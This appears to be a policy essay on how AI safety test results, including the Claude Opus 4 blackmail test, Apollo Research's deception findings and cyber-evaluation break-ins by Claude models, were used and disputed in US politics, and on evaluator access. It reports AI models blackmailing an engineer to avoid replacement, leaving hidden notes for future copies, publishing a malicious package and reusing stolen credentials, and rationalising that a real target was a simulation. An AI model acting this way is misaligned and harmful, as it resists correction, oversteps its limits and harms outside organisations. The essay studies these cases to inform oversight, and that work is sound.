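The British and American governments could test Kimi K3 themselves because Moonshot AI had already released it. Officials usually learn about misbehavior in American models from the companies that built them, and outsiders often cannot repeat the companies' tests. Both supporters and opponents of strict AI rules have quoted the many unflattering results that Anthropic has published about its own models.

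### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long report on its tests. In one group of tests, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company, with instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It could read emails which implied that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. (The 96 per cent rate comes from a later Anthropic study with a similar story.)

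Anthropic published the test's limits along with the 84 per cent figure. It had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called extreme acts such as blackmail rare and difficult to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. It thought they did not reflect a tendency in ordinary use. The 84 per cent figure therefore measures what Opus 4 did when testers left it only two options, a situation that may be rare in real offices.

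The result soon came up at a House hearing on competition with China. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Jack Clark about a paper in which Claude had "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer" in a test scenario. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules for AI, counted the hearing as progress. Dunn's description was accurate but omitted that the testers had left the model only one alternative to blackmail.

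Eighteen months later, Wilcox (2026) used the figure to attack Anthropic in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, published by the conservative outlet The Blaze. Wilcox, a software engineer and business adviser, wrote that Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, though he called the test extreme and simulated. He listed the result among the reasons why Anthropic "has no business lecturing America" on responsible AI, and urged Congress to reject the rules it wanted. But if the figure shows that AI models are dangerous, it undermines his argument, because it is a reason for rules no matter who proposes them. If it shows only what a model does when it has two options in an invented story, it reveals little about Anthropic's record.

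Wilcox also left out the later results. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had attempted blackmail in this evaluation. The company had rebuilt its safety training after seeing how the Claude 4 models behaved.

A developer can push a score towards zero by training a model on scenarios like those in the test, so a reader needs to know how Anthropic reached its low score. In one experiment it trained a model on scenarios very close to the test, using only runs in which the model had behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples also explained the values behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Anthropic then got the same improvement from a set of conversations 28 times smaller, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. It preferred this method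 because the conversations were unlike the test, so the improvement was more likely to carry over to other situations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenes that resembled the test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic added that its audits could not yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action. By then, Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests in January and April, but Anthropic did not discover this until July and August.

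### An evaluator's advice against release

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs, the model tried to write self-propagating malware or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

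Anthropic printed the advice in its report. Its staff had also noticed that the early version obeyed harmful instructions far too readily, and the company attributed Apollo's findings largely, though not entirely, to this flaw. The flaw arose partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training data. It restored the data, made other changes and released the model. It also pointed out that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and that invented names such as "SocialMedia Co." made it hard to judge how often the behaviour would occur in reality. Still, it called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

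Apollo gave Anthropic very unwelcome advice while working for it under contract, so a paid evaluator can still reach an unfavorable verdict. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the version it released, and relied on its own tests to conclude that the final model behaved roughly like others on the market. Anthropic's control over which version Apollo saw therefore limited the outside check more than the contract did. Advocates give an incomplete picture if they quote only Apollo's advice, which concerned a version the public never used, or only Anthropic's reassurance, which rests on the developer's tests alone.

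### Two accounts of the same break-ins

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its own models had entered real organisations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

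Claude Mythos 5 went furthest: it wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could get one. When that failed, it found a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to reach more of its infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

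Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise.

In a letter of 10 August, Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of the House identified the weak point in this reasoning. Anthropic's published evidence for what the models believed seemed to be what the models had written while they worked, and the company's research had found that such writing often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether Anthropic had examined the models' internal activity or re-run them under changed conditions. The objection was fair because Anthropic was able to collect that evidence.

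Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar wrote back on 2 September that the reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information on the results, and that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. He noted that Anthropic also said its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incidents, a claim nobody outside the company could check without the logs.

Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin quoted this sentence in a list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz reprinted. Calvin said that Anthropic later walked the statement back. Amodei replied publicly to Calvin and agreed that some items on the list were mistakes, which Mowshowitz took to include the letter. Calvin's list does not date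 the letter. If Anthropic wrote it in August, it was repeating its July view while its own experiments were still in progress, but if it wrote it later, it was contradicting a conclusion it had already published.

In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment that revised the July account on almost every important point.

| | July account | September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three, after a search of 141,006 test runs | Four, after a search of about 481 million transcripts |
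| Kind of failure | Closer to an operational failure | Misaligned behaviour, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation | The model believed it | The model ignored strong evidence against it |
| The research model that stopped its attack | A sign that newer models may behave better | Possibly luck, since it continued in most re-runs |
| Main evidence | What the models wrote as they worked | Also re-runs with altered evidence and measurements of internal activity |

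In the most informative re-runs, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their own statements, and blamed its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

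The sentence to Congress is literally compatible with some of these findings, because Anthropic still found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. But its contrast is misleading because it mentions misaligned goals and omits misaligned behaviour. It also presents the two causes as alternatives, although each incident needed both. No model could have reached a real company without the open connection, and even with it, a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would have done much less damage. Which cause is emphasised matters for rule-making because a legislator who hears only about the misconfiguration will want standards for test environments, while one who hears about recklessness may want limits on releasing the model.

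The September assessment was less flattering to Anthropic than the July account, which makes it more credible. But Anthropic also used it to argue for slowing down AI development, a policy it already supported, so someone who distrusts the company can find a motive behind either version. The reason to prefer the September assessment is that it rests on experiments as well as the models' own statements.

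Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in August and wrote that Anthropic's and Meta's models had "similarly escaped their control" after OpenAI's models did. But OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of a closed environment, whereas the Claude models used a connection that people had left open. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan cited the incidents in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had already introduced with Jay Obernolte and others. According to CFO Dive, the bill would require companies to report critical safety incidents and create an under-secretary of commerce for AI security.

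### Results that changed a company's own plans

Companies also used unwelcome results to make decisions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of it and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to Casar's September letter. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that OpenAI also chose in early August to slow the release of its newest model, Astra. Both steps followed the result and delayed the company relative to its competitors. OpenAI may also have hoped to calm Congress, but it could have done that with a statement, without the delays.

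The delay to Astra was short. By 12 September the public could use GPT-6 Astra, and Senator Chris Van Hollen was calling for its removal. Casar's letter, citing OpenAI's own report, says a team at the company saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. A later observation led the company to stop a training run. One difference is that the later one involved a victim outside the company.

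In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says Anthropic made similar choices. After trials of whether its models could help people make biological weapons gave worrying results, the company set its filters so strictly that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones. It had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei chose these examples while defending his company, though customers can confirm how strict the filters are. People outside Anthropic quoted the 84 per cent figure from the blackmail test to support views they already held, while its researchers changed how they trained later models because of the same behaviour.

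### Whether a finding pays and whether it is true

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear. He was responding to an essay in which Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. His accusation concerned Anthropic's motives and did not dispute any test. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, concluded after years of weighing corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He added that the accusation was convenient for officials and companies who wanted AI to develop faster.

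Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried but argued that the company gains by presenting safety as a problem it can solve, which makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Wilcox argues that the gain is commercial, since Anthropic sells closed models and restrictions on open-weight models and chip exports would hurt its rivals.

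Amodei's defence was that the company had sacrificed a great deal for safety. In October 2025 he said that it supported the administration where it agreed and proposed alternatives where it did not (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). In 2026 he also listed specific sacrifices, including refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control and backing chip export controls against the wishes of industry partners on whom Anthropic depends. Mowshowitz did not think any of these was a hidden scheme, but thought that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

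Companies on the other side of the argument also have financial interests. Meta put $65 million into its campaign on AI in the midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million of it, according to a New York Times reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a claim about AI risk, almost no industry claim on either side would be credible.

Readers should give an alarming test result less weight if the company that published it had a motive to do so, but the result can still be evidence of danger. Suppose a company that wants regulation would publish such a result in nine out of ten cases where the danger is real and in six out of ten where it is not. Publication then raises the odds that the danger is real by half. Suppose a rival that opposes regulation repeats the test, and would confirm the result in eight out of ten cases where the danger is real and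 in one out of ten where it is not. The rival's confirmation raises the odds eightfold. Sacks's charge could therefore justify asking someone else to repeat the test, but not assuming that the danger isn't real.

Critics could have repeated the blackmail test, because Opus 4 was publicly available and Anthropic had described the scenario. A competitor with a reason to embarrass the company could have rebuilt it and reported whether the model behaved differently when given more options. In an October 2025 statement quoted by Nextgov, Amodei responded to claims that Claude had a political slant by saying that anyone "can cherry-pick outputs from any model". Alarming demonstrations can be cherry-picked too, and readers can guard against this only if other people can test other scenarios.

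Evidence that Anthropic exaggerates danger to obtain favourable rules should come mainly from the rules it asks for. In September 2026 somebody leaked a federal bill that the company had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Calvin and Mowshowitz, who both want strict regulation, criticised it as too weak. It would have overridden parts of state law, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Their complaint that the company wanted lighter rules for itself is nearly the opposite of what Sacks had alleged. In both versions, however, Anthropic would be shaping the law to suit its business, and its draft can show which provisions do so, whereas an alarming test result cannot.

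### METR and its access

Anthropic has commissioned the evaluator METR to investigate its four incidents, so the value of the inquiry depends on METR's independence. Wilcox argues that overlapping donors link Anthropic's backers to AI safety research groups. His main example is Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic whose philanthropy helps fund a centre for AI journalism. He does not name METR, but the same suspicion would apply to any evaluator whose donors or staff have ties to the company.

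Such ties would not all push METR in the same direction. A donor who fears AI might prefer METR to find danger, while an investor in Anthropic, or a former colleague of its staff, might prefer METR to clear the company. A critic who says that METR has ties to "the AI safety world" should therefore say which findings those ties make doubtful. If METR found that Anthropic's models were reckless, its tie to Anthropic would make the finding more credible and its tie to worried donors less credible.

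METR's record gives some evidence about how it treats companies. Its report on the Hugging Face break-in included awkward findings about OpenAI, a company whose cooperation METR needs. Mowshowitz summarised another METR review in his post on Anthropic, under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". An evaluator that wanted only to please would not have questioned the method. But the review's main conclusion was reassuring, and outsiders who distrust METR would need the underlying material to judge it themselves.

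The terms of access can be judged without knowing anyone's loyalties. Under the agreement as Anthropic described it, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. This lets METR look for incidents that Anthropic missed, which is useful because the company's first search missed one. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both parties must consent to an extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but it could legally refuse to extend the agreement. Before the agreement, Casar had asked the company to commit to publishing METR's findings in full and to name a date.

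Britain's AI Security Institute was in a stronger position because it ran its own tests of Mythos 5, with internet access that it had deliberately provided. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online profiles to pressure its maintainer. The institute published the incident on 4 August. Anthropic later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incident too, but it had not decided what to test or whether to make its analysis public. Even so, the institute could run its tests only because Anthropic had let it use a restricted model without the usual safeguards.

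### Who tests and who decides

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for the industry to slow down and included a plan to open Anthropic's systems to outside evaluators. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) collected reactions from Democrats in Congress. Ted Lieu called the access a good step but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off, because an evaluator who finds a danger cannot help much if nobody can stop the model. Ro Khanna asked for a ban on AI that improves itself and for criminal penalties. He also asked Amodei to state his "P(doom)", his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Evaluators cannot check such a number, so the public would have learned Amodei's opinion without gaining evidence.

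A voluntary plan lets the developer choose the evaluator, set the terms and end the arrangement. Anthropic's draft bill would have added compulsion, as Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted with objections. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. The court could also stop a company from using the model internally. Cimino wanted judges to apply a meaningful standard, because the power to halt a model is substantial and someone might abuse it.

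Mowshowitz objected that a dangerous model could do irreversible harm while lawyers argued the case. He wanted the government to block the model first and defend its decision in court afterwards, using a formal procedure instead of an improvised letter like the one that shut down Fable 5. Workplace safety law has a similar procedure, which lets the government ask a court for a temporary order without notifying the employer. Either procedure would have improved on the Fable 5 case, because the government would have had to show its evidence to a judge quickly and Anthropic could have presented its comparison with weaker models.

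His stronger objection was about the evaluator. He expected the developer to pick it, and it would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Cimino acknowledged the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for a lenient tester, and said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent it. Without a rule against this, a developer could commission five evaluators and give the court only the mildest report. A register of evaluations, like the one for clinical trials, would prevent most of this if developers also had to submit every result, whoever paid the evaluators.

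The bill's definitions would also have affected how much the public learned. Its threshold for catastrophic risk came from California law, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in came nowhere near it. Cimino said that the draft separately required a report when a model "breaks containment and gains access to outside systems". That would probably cover OpenAI's incident, but a company could argue that it did not cover Anthropic's, because the Claude models went out through an open connection and so had no containment to break. Whether a company had to report an incident could therefore depend on whether it was called an "escape" or a "misconfiguration".

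To check a company's result, its opponents would need the record of what the model did, access to the model to repeat the test, and an evaluator the developer had not chosen. None of these proposals would provide all three. Casar's demand for the logs covers the record, and Anthropic partly met it by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript in September. Anyone can now read the reasoning that led the model to attack. But only selected organisations can use Mythos 5, so outsiders who doubt Anthropic's re-runs cannot repeat them.

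The draft bill comes closest on the other two points, provided that the government, not the developer, appoints the evaluator. The department would then have its own expert with access to the model, and the developer would have a strong incentive to expose that expert's mistakes before a judge. In the economists' models, opposed advocates inform a decision-maker well in this situation. Campaigners, rival companies and the press would still depend on how much of the evidence the court made public. The court could keep a working method of attack secret and still publish the kind of figures that the public never received in the dispute over Fable 5.
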